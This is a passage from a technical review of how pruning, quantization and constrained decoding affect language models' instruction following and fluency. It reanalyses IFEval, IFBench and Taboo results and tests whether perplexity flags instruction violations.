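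Much of the damage seems to be a general failure to write coherently. Salim and colleagues counted a response as degenerate, meaning extremely repetitive, if a compression program could shrink it to under 30% of its size or if one three-word sequence made up more than half of it. In a second series of pruned models, the degenerate share of IFEval responses rose from 9% before pruning to between 50% and 70% at half the original size. Some of the 9% are false alarms, since lists and JSON also compress well. On a maths problem about someone's age, one pruned model wrote out a long sum of threes and fives and answered 9.

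Corpus perplexity is poorly suited to catching this failure, because the model never has to continue its own writing.

The second series also qualifies the claim that instruction following fails first. Salim and colleagues pruned these models using passages from books, school maths problems or a mixture as calibration data:

| | Unpruned | 10% pruned, books | 30% pruned, books | 30% pruned, maths |
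|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average of four scores) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge and science questions | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| School maths problems | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.51 |

With books as calibration data, the model lost most of its maths ability at 10% pruning, when its IFEval score had barely changed. At 30%, the IFEval and knowledge scores had both fallen by about a third. The comparison of the 8B model left out written maths, which would probably have failed before instruction following.

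Calibrating on maths problems preserved much of the models' maths ability but made almost no difference to their IFEval scores. Neither kind of calibration data contained general instructions, so we don't know whether such data would have protected IFEval scores in the same way. Salim and colleagues also trained the pruned models on general instructions, with mixed results. At 40% pruning, this raised the IFEval score from 0.38 to 0.47 in the model calibrated on maths but left it at 0.40 in the one calibrated on books. They ran each configuration only once.

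### Pruned base models that score higher on IFEval

Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, reports what looks like the opposite result. Martra pruned two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, by deleting neurons from their feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. Perplexity on WikiText got worse at every step, yet every pruned version scored higher on IFEval than the original:

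| Neurons removed | 1B perplexity | 1B IFEval | 3B perplexity | 3B IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57 | 10.4% | 9.26 | 9.4% |
| 10% | 17.50 | 14.2% | 11.88 | 13.1% |
| 20% | 25.05 | 12.8% | 15.86 | 12.2% |
| 30% | 38.58 | 18.1% | 23.35 | 15.3% |
| 40% | 56.33 | 15.2% | 42.18 | 16.5% |
| 50% | 117.04 | 15.3% | 74.83 | 16.3% |
| 60% | 322.95 | 13.7% | 162.47 | 13.3% |

Martra highlights that the 1B model rose from 10.4% to 15.2% at 40% pruning and suggests that pruning may remove spurious patterns that interfere with instructions.

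Although the scores are low, random variation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern of gains. The scores correspond to whole numbers of IFEval's 541 prompts, and the highlighted gain is a rise from 56 prompts to 82. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. For the 3B model at 10% pruning, a gap as large as the rise from 51 prompts to 71 would arise about 5% of the time. Neither result is conclusive, but the largest gains, to 98 and 89 prompts, are about 3.5 standard errors above the original scores. All 12 pruned versions also scored higher than their originals, although these comparisons are not independent because six of them share each baseline.

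At 60% pruning, the 1B model had a perplexity of 323 and did no better than guessing on a four-option knowledge test, but it passed 13.7% of the IFEval prompts, more than the intact model. This doesn't mean the pruned models understood instructions better. It seems more likely that badly damaged models pass some prompts by accident, since rambling text can satisfy a minimum word count and text with little punctuation can satisfy a ban on commas. An intact base model may do worse on such prompts because it continues them in fluent, well-punctuated prose.

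One could test this by checking the pruned model's responses against instructions taken from other prompts. If they passed nearly as often as they do with their own instructions, the score would reflect the general form of the text and not whether the model followed its instructions. It would also help to know which of IFEval's 25 instruction types account for the gains.

The instruction-tuned version of the 1B model supports the idea of an accidental floor. Its IFEval score fell from 36.4% to 14.6% at 40% pruning and 13.7% at 60%. The base model also scored 13.7% at 60%, and by then both models had near-zero maths scores and chance-level knowledge scores, as one would expect of any two models with little ability left. Martra interprets the matching IFEval scores differently, as a sign that pruning removes what instruction tuning added while preserving the base model's own ability to follow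 instructions.

The gains also come from a single pruning criterion, which keeps the neurons whose incoming weights span the widest range. Martra tried three others on the 1B model and rejected them because they raised perplexity too much at only 10% pruning. The chosen criterion raised WikiText perplexity by 54%, one alternative raised it by 385%, and the other two made it too large to compute. Martra says the rejected criteria don't produce the IFEval gains, but the comparison reports only perplexity. If damaged models do pass prompts by accident, models pruned with the rejected criteria might have shown similar gains.

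### Quantization and sparsity

The best evidence on milder compression comes from Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, who ran IFEval on compressed versions of six instruction-tuned models. They quantized parameters to four bits with several methods, including AWQ, which scales the parameters to protect the most important ones. They also used SparseGPT to set half of the parameters in the main layers to zero, either in any position or in the 2:4 pattern. The table gives the prompt-level strict score:

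| Model | Uncompressed | AWQ, 4-bit | Half zero, any position | Half zero, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 71.0% | 63.6% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 74.1% | 67.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.7% | 77.6% | 74.3% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite 16B | 43.1% | 35.5% | 26.4% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.0% | 80.6% | 76.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.4% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 71.3% |

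Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the differences between the AWQ and original models could be due to chance. The exception is DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which failed 41 more prompts after quantization. Pruning did more damage in every model, and the 2:4 pattern did much more damage than zeros in arbitrary positions, even though both removed the same number of parameters. The pruning ratio is therefore a good measure of damage only within one method. Salim and colleagues' structural pruning removed just 30% of the 8B model but reduced its IFEval score to 0.41.

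Ning and colleagues also compare the prompt-level score with the instruction-level score. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 2:4 pattern cut the instruction-level score from 82.4% to 52.5%, which is 64% of its original value, and cut the prompt-level score to 53% of its original value. They conclude that a compressed model tends to lose the ability to coordinate several constraints before it loses the ability to recognize each one.

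Independent failures would produce much the same gap. If failures are independent, a model that follows 82.4% of instructions satisfies 67.8% of prompts with two instructions, and one that follows 52.5% satisfies 27.6%. The prompt-level score would then keep 41% of its value on two-instruction prompts and 64% on one-instruction prompts. IFEval prompts have one to three instructions, so the observed 53% is about what we would expect without any special loss of coordination.

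Von Rad and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern on IFBench, another benchmark of constraints that a program can check. They tested three quantization methods and two pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| Quantized | 25.3–28.3% | 27.3–30.0% |
| Half zero, any position | 20.7–25.0% | 20.7–25.3% |
| Half zero, 2:4 | 12.3–14.7% | 21.3–22.0% |

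All the scores are multiples of 1/300, which suggests that the test used about 300 prompts. If so, the 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 33% for uncompressed Llama and about 25% to 35% for uncompressed Qwen. The quantized scores all fall within these intervals. Llama's 2:4 scores are clearly worse, since the interval for even the better of the two has an upper limit of about 19%. The order of the pruned Qwen versions means little because their scores are all within 5 points of one another.

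Multi-step maths performance again fell more than instruction following. When Wanda set half of Llama's parameters to zero, its IFBench score fell from 28.3% to 20.7%, while its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. Calibration again made a difference, as SparseGPT's maths score rose from 36.9% to 55% when reasoning problems replaced web text as the calibration data.

### Right on classification, wrong on calculation

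Salim and Martra each pruned with one main method. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on the same model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and reported WikiText perplexity alongside performance on financial tasks. These tasks include classification, such as judging the sentiment of a financial sentence, and question answering, which mostly requires calculations from company reports and tables.

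| Method | WikiText perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Simple rounding, 4-bit | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT, half zero | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda, half zero in a 4:8 pattern | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

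Ranking the six compressed models by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by classification accuracy. On numerical questions, GPTQ has the second-best perplexity but only the fourth-best accuracy, losing 5.5 points while AWQ loses 1.7. The two pruned models still have the worst perplexity and the worst accuracy, so the ranking fails only among models with similar perplexities.

The scoring methods probably explain part of the contrast. Ye and colleagues scored classification from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible labels, so the model wrote nothing, much as in a perplexity test. For the numerical questions, it had to write out its reasoning and reach an answer within 2,048 tokens. The uncompressed models usually hit this limit on under 4% of questions, but the most damaged pruned version did so on about 45%. The responses Ye and colleagues inspected were repetitive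 or off track, like the loops that Salim and colleagues found.

GPTQ's good perplexity may also be partly due to its calibration data. Unlike simple rounding, GPTQ uses calibration data to adjust the stored values, and in this comparison that data came from WikiText, as did the perplexity test. Ye and colleagues suggest that adjusting to general text preserves the language skills needed for classification better than the skills needed for multi-step calculation, though they note that their comparison can't establish this.

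Calibrating instead on financial tasks recovered 8.6 of the 18.3 points that SparseGPT had lost on numerical questions, and 8.1 of the 40.8 that Wanda had lost. Switching from WikiText to general web text brought no consistent improvement. The calibration data can change what a compressed model can do, and perplexity on general text cannot show which ability benefited.

These results all concern accuracy. The judge that scored the numerical answers was designed to accept different formats, such as 0.146 and 14.6%, so a developer who needs one particular format would have to test for it separately.

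### Perplexity as a first check

No single study here reports perplexity and IFEval for a range of methods on an instruction-tuned model. But three of them tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with some of the same methods, so we can assemble a rough comparison:

| Method | WikiText perplexity (Ye and colleagues) | IFEval, prompt-level strict (Ning and colleagues) | IFBench (von Rad and colleagues) |
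|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | 74.7% | 28.3% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 7.49 | 73.0% | 25.3% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.62 | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| SparseGPT, half zero | 9.57 | 67.5% | 25.0% |

The calibration data differed between studies, so these are not exactly the same compressed models. Still, the method with by far the worst perplexity also has the lowest compliance on both benchmarks. GPTQ again has better perplexity than AWQ but lower compliance, though only by 6 prompts on IFEval and about 9 on IFBench. In Ning and colleagues' results for other models, neither method is consistently better.

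Perplexity here measures general damage to the model. SparseGPT's drop in compliance from 74.7% to 67.5% would by itself add about 0.10 nats to the loss on a compliant response, or 0.0002 nats per token over 500 tokens. The loss on WikiText rose by 0.28 nats per token, over a thousand times as much, so almost all of that rise must come from worse prediction in general. Perplexity and compliance get worse together because removing parameters harms both, though not necessarily in proportion.

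A large rise in perplexity is therefore a good reason to reject a compressed model, or at least to test it closely before using it. In Ye and colleagues' data, both methods that raised perplexity by more than 30% caused heavy losses on both kinds of task.

A small rise in perplexity doesn't show that the model is safe to use. GPTQ raised perplexity by less than 4%, but the model's score on numerical questions still fell by 5.5 points. Perplexity is also a poor basis for choosing between methods with close scores, particularly if one of them used calibration data similar to the test text. And when a base model already follows few instructions, as in Martra's experiments, its IFEval score may rise even as the model deteriorates badly.

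After the perplexity check, developers should run the original and compressed models on the same prompts and count constraint violations. They should also check for repetitive responses and responses that reach the length limit, since both are common signs of damage from pruning. With 541 prompts and a compliance rate near 75%, a difference of less than about 5 points could be due to chance if the two runs are treated as independent. Comparing the models prompt by prompt can detect smaller differences. Ruling out a loss of one or two points will probably require several thousand prompts.

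## Experiments that force constraints during generation

During generation, constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the constraint, so the compliance rate can in principle reach 100%. It does not change the model's weights, so corpus perplexity stays the same. To measure how blocking affects the text, researchers usually report judge perplexity alongside compliance. In some experiments the text gets much worse, but the constraint itself is often not the main reason.

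### Masking one token at a time

Take the toy model from the first section, which has four possible words after "So long and thanks for", and ban the word "your":

| Token | Model's probability | After the mask | After renormalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.518 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.388 |
| your | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.094 |

The mask sets the banned token's probability to zero. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.85, so the software divides each by 0.85 to make them sum to one again. It then picks a token from the last column, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

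A simple word ban needs only a list of tokens, but generating valid JSON or program code requires a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual method, in which a parser reads the text so far and returns every token that the grammar allows next. This works with greedy decoding or random sampling, but it requires the model's full next-token probabilities, which services such as OpenAI's did not provide at the time.

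### How masking distorts the model's choices

A token passes the mask if at least one valid continuation exists, however improbable. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, show the consequences with a grammar that accepts only 17 strings, which are 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, consider a model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. All 17 valid strings are then equally likely, so sampling from the model and keeping only valid strings would produce 00000 one time in 17. Masking produces it half the time, because the first digit is 0 in half of all runs and the mask then allows only zeros.

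The correct probability of a token depends on what can follow it:

correct probability ∝ model's probability × chance that a free continuation would comply

| First digit | Model's probability | Chance of compliance | Correct probability | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/17 | 1/2 |

Masking in effect treats any nonzero chance of compliance as 1. Calculating the actual chance requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) notes is generally impractical.

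The distortion can make a model break its other instructions. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral, Mistral's open model, for a binary string ending in 1. It complied about 90% of the time without a grammar, but only 30% of the time with masking for the grammar above. In their illustration, the mask forces the string 00000 once the first digit is 0, even though the model gives that string a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the unconstrained strings could have any length. Still, enforcing the grammar seems to have made the model break the instruction far more often.

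The same thing happens with ordinary sentences. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, allowed GPT-2 Small to begin a sentence either with "It" or with one other opening, and sampled 200 sentences for each of three openings. They also estimated from Llama 3.1 8B how often each opening should occur relative to "It":

| Alternative to "It" | Expected ratio | Sentences with masking |
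|---|---|---|
| The | 10.10 to 1 | 110 to 90 |
| The first | 0.11 to 1 | 126 to 74 |
| The first rule of Fight Club is | 0.00000126 to 1 | 112 to 88 |

The masked model chooses between "The" and "It" based on the first word alone, and after "The" it has to complete the opening. GPT-2's probabilities may differ from Llama's, but GPT-2 surely doesn't assign over half the probability among these sentences to ones about Fight Club.

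### Correcting the distortion

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which generates responses freely and discards those that violate the constraint. It is often too slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for test files for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 samples satisfied the required grammar.

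Park and colleagues propose a compromise called ASAp. It starts with ordinary masking but records how much probability the mask removed along each path. After it produces 00000 once, its record shows that almost nothing valid follows an initial 0, so it lowers the weight of that digit in later samples. The weights eventually converge to the correct ones, but *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the algorithm slows down when there are many errors, because it has to encounter each one separately. On the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were even further from the correct distribution than masked samples.

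Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start with a masked sample, cut it at a random point and write a new ending, also with masking. They accept or reject the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions, adjusted for how likely masking was to produce each. Every version is valid, and repeated edits bring the samples closer to the correct distribution. In one variant, cuts are more likely where the model's uncertainty, measured by perplexity, is high. The researchers used the resulting files to look for bugs in software, and these files exercised more of the program's code than masked samples did.

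Özgü and colleagues make the correction quickly by training a small model to estimate the chance of compliance from the parser's state, using 1,000 unconstrained responses per grammar. With its estimates, the KL divergence from the correct distribution was 75–80% lower than with masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long.

All of these methods try to reproduce what the model would have written if it had happened to comply, so at best their output is as good as the model's own compliant writing.

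### Steering a diffusion model

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with random noise and refines every position in the text together over many steps. Kim and colleagues' method, Diffinity, steers one such model, PLAID, towards texts that match a regular expression, a formula for a pattern of characters.

At each step, Diffinity calculates the chance that a text drawn from the model's current probabilities would match the pattern. Suppose the pattern allows only "cat" and "cut". If "c" has a probability of 0.7 in the first position, "a" and "u" have 0.3 and 0.5 in the second, and "t" has 0.5 in the third, the chance is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.28. Diffinity then adjusts the next refinement to raise this chance. Because it evaluates the whole text before fixing any word, it avoids openings that cannot lead to a match.

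The researchers tested 110 patterns for ordinary sentences, such as two given words with exactly two others between them. They measured perplexity with Llama 3.1 8B and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate fluency out of 100. For the constrained methods, both measures cover only the texts that satisfied the pattern.

| Method | Patterns satisfied | Judge perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAID, unconstrained | – | 61.6 | 46.0 |
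| PLAID with Diffinity | 92.9% | 60.0 | 35.8 |
| GPT-2 Large with masking | 20.5% | 68 to 402, by type of pattern | 37.2 |
| LLaDA, unconstrained | – | 23.9 | – |
| LLaDA with DINGO | 95.5–100%, by type of pattern | 222.8 | 3.4–4.0, by type of pattern |

LLaDA is a stronger diffusion model that fills in blanked-out tokens. DINGO, a form of constrained decoding for such models, achieved almost perfect compliance, but the text it produced was nearly incoherent.

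Masking can yield a compliance rate as low as 20.5% because it guarantees compliance only for texts that reach a valid end, and these texts were limited to 64 tokens. If the pattern requires "cat" as the second word and the model assigns a low probability to "cat" after its first word, it can keep adding letters to the first word until it runs out of tokens. The mask allows this because a valid ending remains possible at every step.

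Masking did better on 70 JSON formats, where GPT-2 Large with masking complied 77.0% of the time and Diffinity complied 68.4% of the time. Diffinity's task was also easier because it could write anything before and after the JSON. When the researchers required the text to end after the JSON, Diffinity's rate fell to 33.6%. A program that reads the output would normally need the stricter version.

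The perplexities for GPT-2 should also be read with caution, because some are based on very few texts. Each main type had 20 patterns with 20 samples per pattern, so GPT-2 Large's satisfaction rate of 0.5% on one type means that only two of 400 texts complied, and its perplexity of 68.1 for that type comes from those two. GPT-2 Medium's perplexity for the same type is 1,946.8, apparently from a single text.

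### JSON answers from base and tuned models

Judge perplexity can't show whether an answer is right. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, therefore measured task performance. They tested 11 models with four to eight billion parameters, with and without a mask that forced the answer into JSON. They conclude that constrained decoding often helps base models and frequently hurts instruction-tuned ones on generation tasks. Their results are more mixed than that:

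| Task | Base models that improved | Tuned models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 2 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 2 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Factual accuracy of short biographies | 3 of 5 | 5 of 6 |

Tuned models' scores could drop sharply. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 77.4% to 38.6% on IFEval. Conflicting constraints may explain part of the drop, because an answer inside JSON can't end with an exact closing phrase or avoid quotation marks if the checker evaluates the whole output.

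The biographies are the main exception. Tuned models generally listed fewer facts in JSON (45 instead of 103 for Llama), and a shorter biography can leave out the details a model is most likely to get wrong. The mask usually made less difference on multiple-choice questions, though for these the researchers compared only the probabilities of the listed answers.

Some base models scored much higher with the mask. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 1.8% to 16.6% on IFEval. But all five base models scored between 12.8% and 18.7% with the mask, compared with 1.8% to 20.5% without it. This narrow range resembles the accidental floor that seemed to explain the results for Martra's pruned models. A short JSON answer may pass certain prompts because of its form, whichever model wrote it.

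Schall and de Melo also examined the models' log probabilities and found that JSON leads models to use less probable wording than they otherwise would. This is consistent with the losses on reading comprehension, but it can't be the whole explanation, because JSON also improved most of the tuned models' biographies.

### Banned words in the game of Taboo

In Taboo, a player describes a word without using a list of forbidden words, and others try to guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave models 194 cards from the game's Italian edition. They compared a prompt listing the forbidden words with two kinds of constrained decoding. One blocks every token that could begin a forbidden word or a related form. The other lets the model finish each word, checks it, and goes back to try again if it is forbidden.

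The table shows the share of descriptions that broke no rule, including the rule against using the target word itself:

| Model | No ban | Prompt | Blocked tokens | Checked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

For the reasoning version of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, prompting worked better than either kind of constrained decoding. Constrained decoding almost eliminated the forbidden words, but the model revealed the target word in 7.7% of descriptions when tokens were blocked and 12.4% when words were checked, compared with 2.1% when it was prompted. None of the three methods prohibited the target word. When a mask removes the obvious words for a description, renormalization raises the probability of all the remaining words,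 including the target.

Blocking tokens in advance can also be crude. On the card for "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, the forbidden phrase "per la miseria" contains the common words "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"), so the software blocked 2,171 tokens.

Candussio and colleagues measured whether a description worked by asking people and two language models to guess the word, rather than by using judge perplexity. People guessed correctly from 38.1% of the descriptions written with constrained decoding and 23.4% of those written with a prompt. These percentages match 24 of 63 and 15 of 64, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers suggest that blocking makes the model use less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while including the list in the prompt leads to overcautious descriptions that give too little information.

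Some descriptions were fluent but useless. Under constrained decoding, Gemma described semolina as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear. That sentence would probably be quite predictable to a judge model, because it doesn't identify its subject as semolina.

### Judge perplexity prefers repetition

Judge perplexity has a serious weakness even as a measure of fluency alone. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) compared ways of making models write about a given topic: prompting, fine-tuning, and three kinds of activation steering, which alters the model's internal values as it writes. The study did not test constrained decoding, but it evaluated text in the same way. OLMo2-13B computed perplexity, and a larger OLMo2 model rated fluency. The larger model's ratings agreed substantially with human ratings of 1,200 texts.

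Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. Some texts written about carrots show why:

| Text | Judge perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences on carrots as a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A literary sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

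After the first few repetitions, the judge predicts each word with almost complete certainty, and the average over all the tokens hides the strange beginning. The question is grammatical but short and unusual, so the judge has little context for predicting it.

The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure, did better. It is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and its correlation with fluency was 0.81. The ratio is 3 ÷ 18, or 0.17, for the repeated phrase and 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86, for the question. It worked largely because the typical failure in these experiments was repetition. A list of random words with no repeats would have the highest possible ratio, 1, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that the measure would detect subtler damage from better methods.

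The diffusion experiments show the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found ten texts that broke a word-length pattern by repeating phrases. Their perplexity under Llama was 19.6, far better than the 60.7 for texts that satisfied the pattern, but their fluency rating was only 1.0, compared with 43.3. Stronger steering also lowered Diffinity's average perplexity from 73.6 to 60.0, while fluency fell from 39.4 to 35.8. Kim and colleagues think the lower perplexity shows that steering stabilizes the process. They may be right, but a reader who saw only the perplexities would think the writing had improved.

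High judge perplexity can still indicate poor fluency. LLaDA's output had a judge perplexity of 222.8 and fluency ratings below 5. A sharp rise in perplexity is therefore worth investigating, but a low value should count as evidence of fluency only after a check for repetition.

### Does compliance have to cost fluency?

Even a perfect method can raise perplexity if compliant text is rare. As the mathematical section showed, this effect is spread over the whole response, so it matters mainly in short texts.

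If a model would satisfy one of the sentence patterns by itself once in 1,000 attempts, forcing the pattern would add −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats, which over 64 tokens would raise perplexity by about 11%. In Mahesh's experiment with even shorter sentences, requiring both kinds of word raised judge perplexity by 45%. That increase comes to 4.5 nats over a 12-token sentence, about what one would expect from a constraint that the model satisfies 1% of the time, so the constraint's rarity could explain the whole increase.

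Rarity alone can't plausibly explain why LLaDA's perplexity rose by a factor of 9.3, or roughly 143 nats over 64 tokens. If it were the only cause, the model would satisfy these patterns about once in 10⁶² attempts, yet they require only common words in certain positions or a word of a certain length. This estimate uses the judge's probabilities in place of LLaDA's, and compliant sentences might also be somewhat odder than average. But PLAID with Diffinity satisfied most of the same patterns with no rise in perplexity, so the decoding method appears to be the main cause.

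Diffinity also reduced fluency. Its fluency rating was 10 points below that of unconstrained PLAID, a drop that did not show up at all in judge perplexity. A constraint can do almost no harm when it requires little beyond what the model already does, as when Roush and colleagues filtered out the letter "e" on models they had already tuned to avoid it.

A better experiment would compare masked responses with compliant responses that the same model wrote freely. The freely written responses can be collected by rejection sampling, which follows the correct distribution exactly, so any systematic difference in fluency between the two groups would come from the mask. At the rate observed for SQLite files, collecting 100 compliant responses would take about 25,000 attempts. For a word limit or a simple word ban, a few hundred attempts would often be enough.

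## Whether perplexity identifies the responses that violate an instruction

In the one direct test, a model's self-perplexity was no better than chance at identifying which responses violated an instruction. This suggests that sending the least certain responses to a person for review would catch no more violations than sending random ones. The probability a model assigns to a specific forbidden word predicts violations better, but it applies to only some kinds of constraint.

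The usual score for a warning sign is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, define it as the probability that an error receives a higher uncertainty score than a non-error. For perplexity, this is the probability that a randomly chosen violating response has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen compliant one. Suppose two violating responses have perplexities of 2.0 and 3.0, and two compliant ones have 1.5 and 2.5. The violating response has the higher perplexity in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and below 0.5 means that violating responses tend to have the lower perplexity.

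### Self-perplexity on IFEval

Heo and colleagues had four instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024 answer the IFEval prompts with greedy decoding, and used IFEval's checks to label each response. The models followed between 54% and 64% of the instructions. The researchers then tested several measures that might identify the failures, including sequence probability, which is the probability of the whole response without perplexity's adjustment for length. They also asked each model to rate its response from 0 to 9. Separately, they asked whether the response followed the instructions and measured the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

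| Model | Perplexity | Sequence probability | Rating from 0 to 9 | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Perplexity scored below 0.5 for all four models, so reading the highest-perplexity responses first would have found slightly fewer violations than reading responses in random order.

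Each figure is an unweighted average over eight groups of instructions, and two groups account for much of the shortfall. For instructions about how a response must start or end, perplexity scored 0.33 and 0.30 on the two Llama models. For instructions to include certain content, such as placeholders in square brackets, it scored between 0.25 and 0.39 on all four models. These scores depend on few violations, because the models followed the content instructions 79–89% of the time. The scores may be low because bracketed placeholders are less predictable than ordinary prose, so that including them raises perplexity. In the other six groups, the scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.50.

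Perplexity did not identify violations of the punctuation instructions, even though the models followed these instructions only 11–24% of the time. It scored 0.45 to 0.50 on them. Heo and colleagues suggest that the instructions are hard for models because nearly all of their training text has normal punctuation.

### The effects of length and quality

Sequence probability likely did better than perplexity because violating responses in Heo and colleagues' data tended to be longer than compliant ones, and sequence probability falls as responses get longer. Suppose two responses both have a perplexity of 1.5, but one has 200 tokens and the other 300. Their total losses are 81 and 122 nats, so the longer response has a far lower sequence probability even though their average loss per token is the same.

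That advantage is unreliable. In every model, responses that violated instructions about punctuation or about how to start or end were longer than compliant ones, but for instructions about keywords, language or required content, the compliant responses were often longer. A system that relied on sequence probability would mostly flag long responses. When Agnimo and colleagues studied false and unsupported statements, they used the number of tokens as a baseline to see whether each method added anything beyond length. Heo and colleagues' comparison would have benefited from the same baseline.

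Answer quality also affects a model's uncertainty. Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how well each response did the underlying task, apart from the instruction, and compared this with the rating that Llama 2 7B gave its own responses:

| | High task quality | Low task quality |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction | 7.53 | 7.00 |
| Broke the instruction | 7.42 | 6.64 |

Low quality reduced the model's rating by 0.53 to 0.78 points, while breaking the instruction reduced it by 0.11 to 0.36. The model rated good answers that broke the instruction higher than poor answers that followed it. The table covers stated ratings, but perplexity probably has the same problem, since a model can assign low probability to an answer's facts or wording even when the answer follows the instruction.

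Differences in the severity of the violations make it harder to compare models. GPT-4 also scored how well each response followed its instruction. The gap between compliant and violating responses was 1.11 points for Llama 2 13B but only 0.54 for Llama 2 7B, whose violations were more often subtle. A measure such as perplexity could therefore seem less able to detect violations on the 7B model because those violations are harder to spot.

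### Responses of similar length and quality

To control for these factors, Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 write compliant, clearly wrong and subtly wrong responses of similar length, and they kept only those with high task quality. One task is to write a short résumé that includes the words "friends" and "Hanson". The compliant version includes both words, the clearly wrong one neither, and the subtly wrong one only "Hanson". The easy test compares compliant responses with clearly wrong ones, and the hard test with subtly wrong ones. A third set, called "realistic", contains good-quality responses by five models, whose lengths differ naturally.

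The researchers also trained a probe for each model. This is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal values to predict whether a response follows the instruction. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models:

| Signal | Easy | Hard | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Sequence probability | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.61–0.63 |
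| Rating from 0 to 9 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Yes-or-no question | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Probe | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.61–0.72 |

Sequence probability's performance fell to chance or below when compliant and violating responses were similar in length. It recovered on the realistic set, where violating responses were again longer. This is strong evidence that length explains the success of sequence probability on IFEval.

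Perplexity identified violations slightly better than chance in the easy and hard tests, but each model was scoring GPT-4's text, so these tests did not measure self-perplexity. A model could assign high perplexity to violations that it might never have written itself. On IFEval, each model scored its own greedy output, so there was less reason to expect violations to have high perplexity. In the realistic set, most responses came from models other than the one scoring them.

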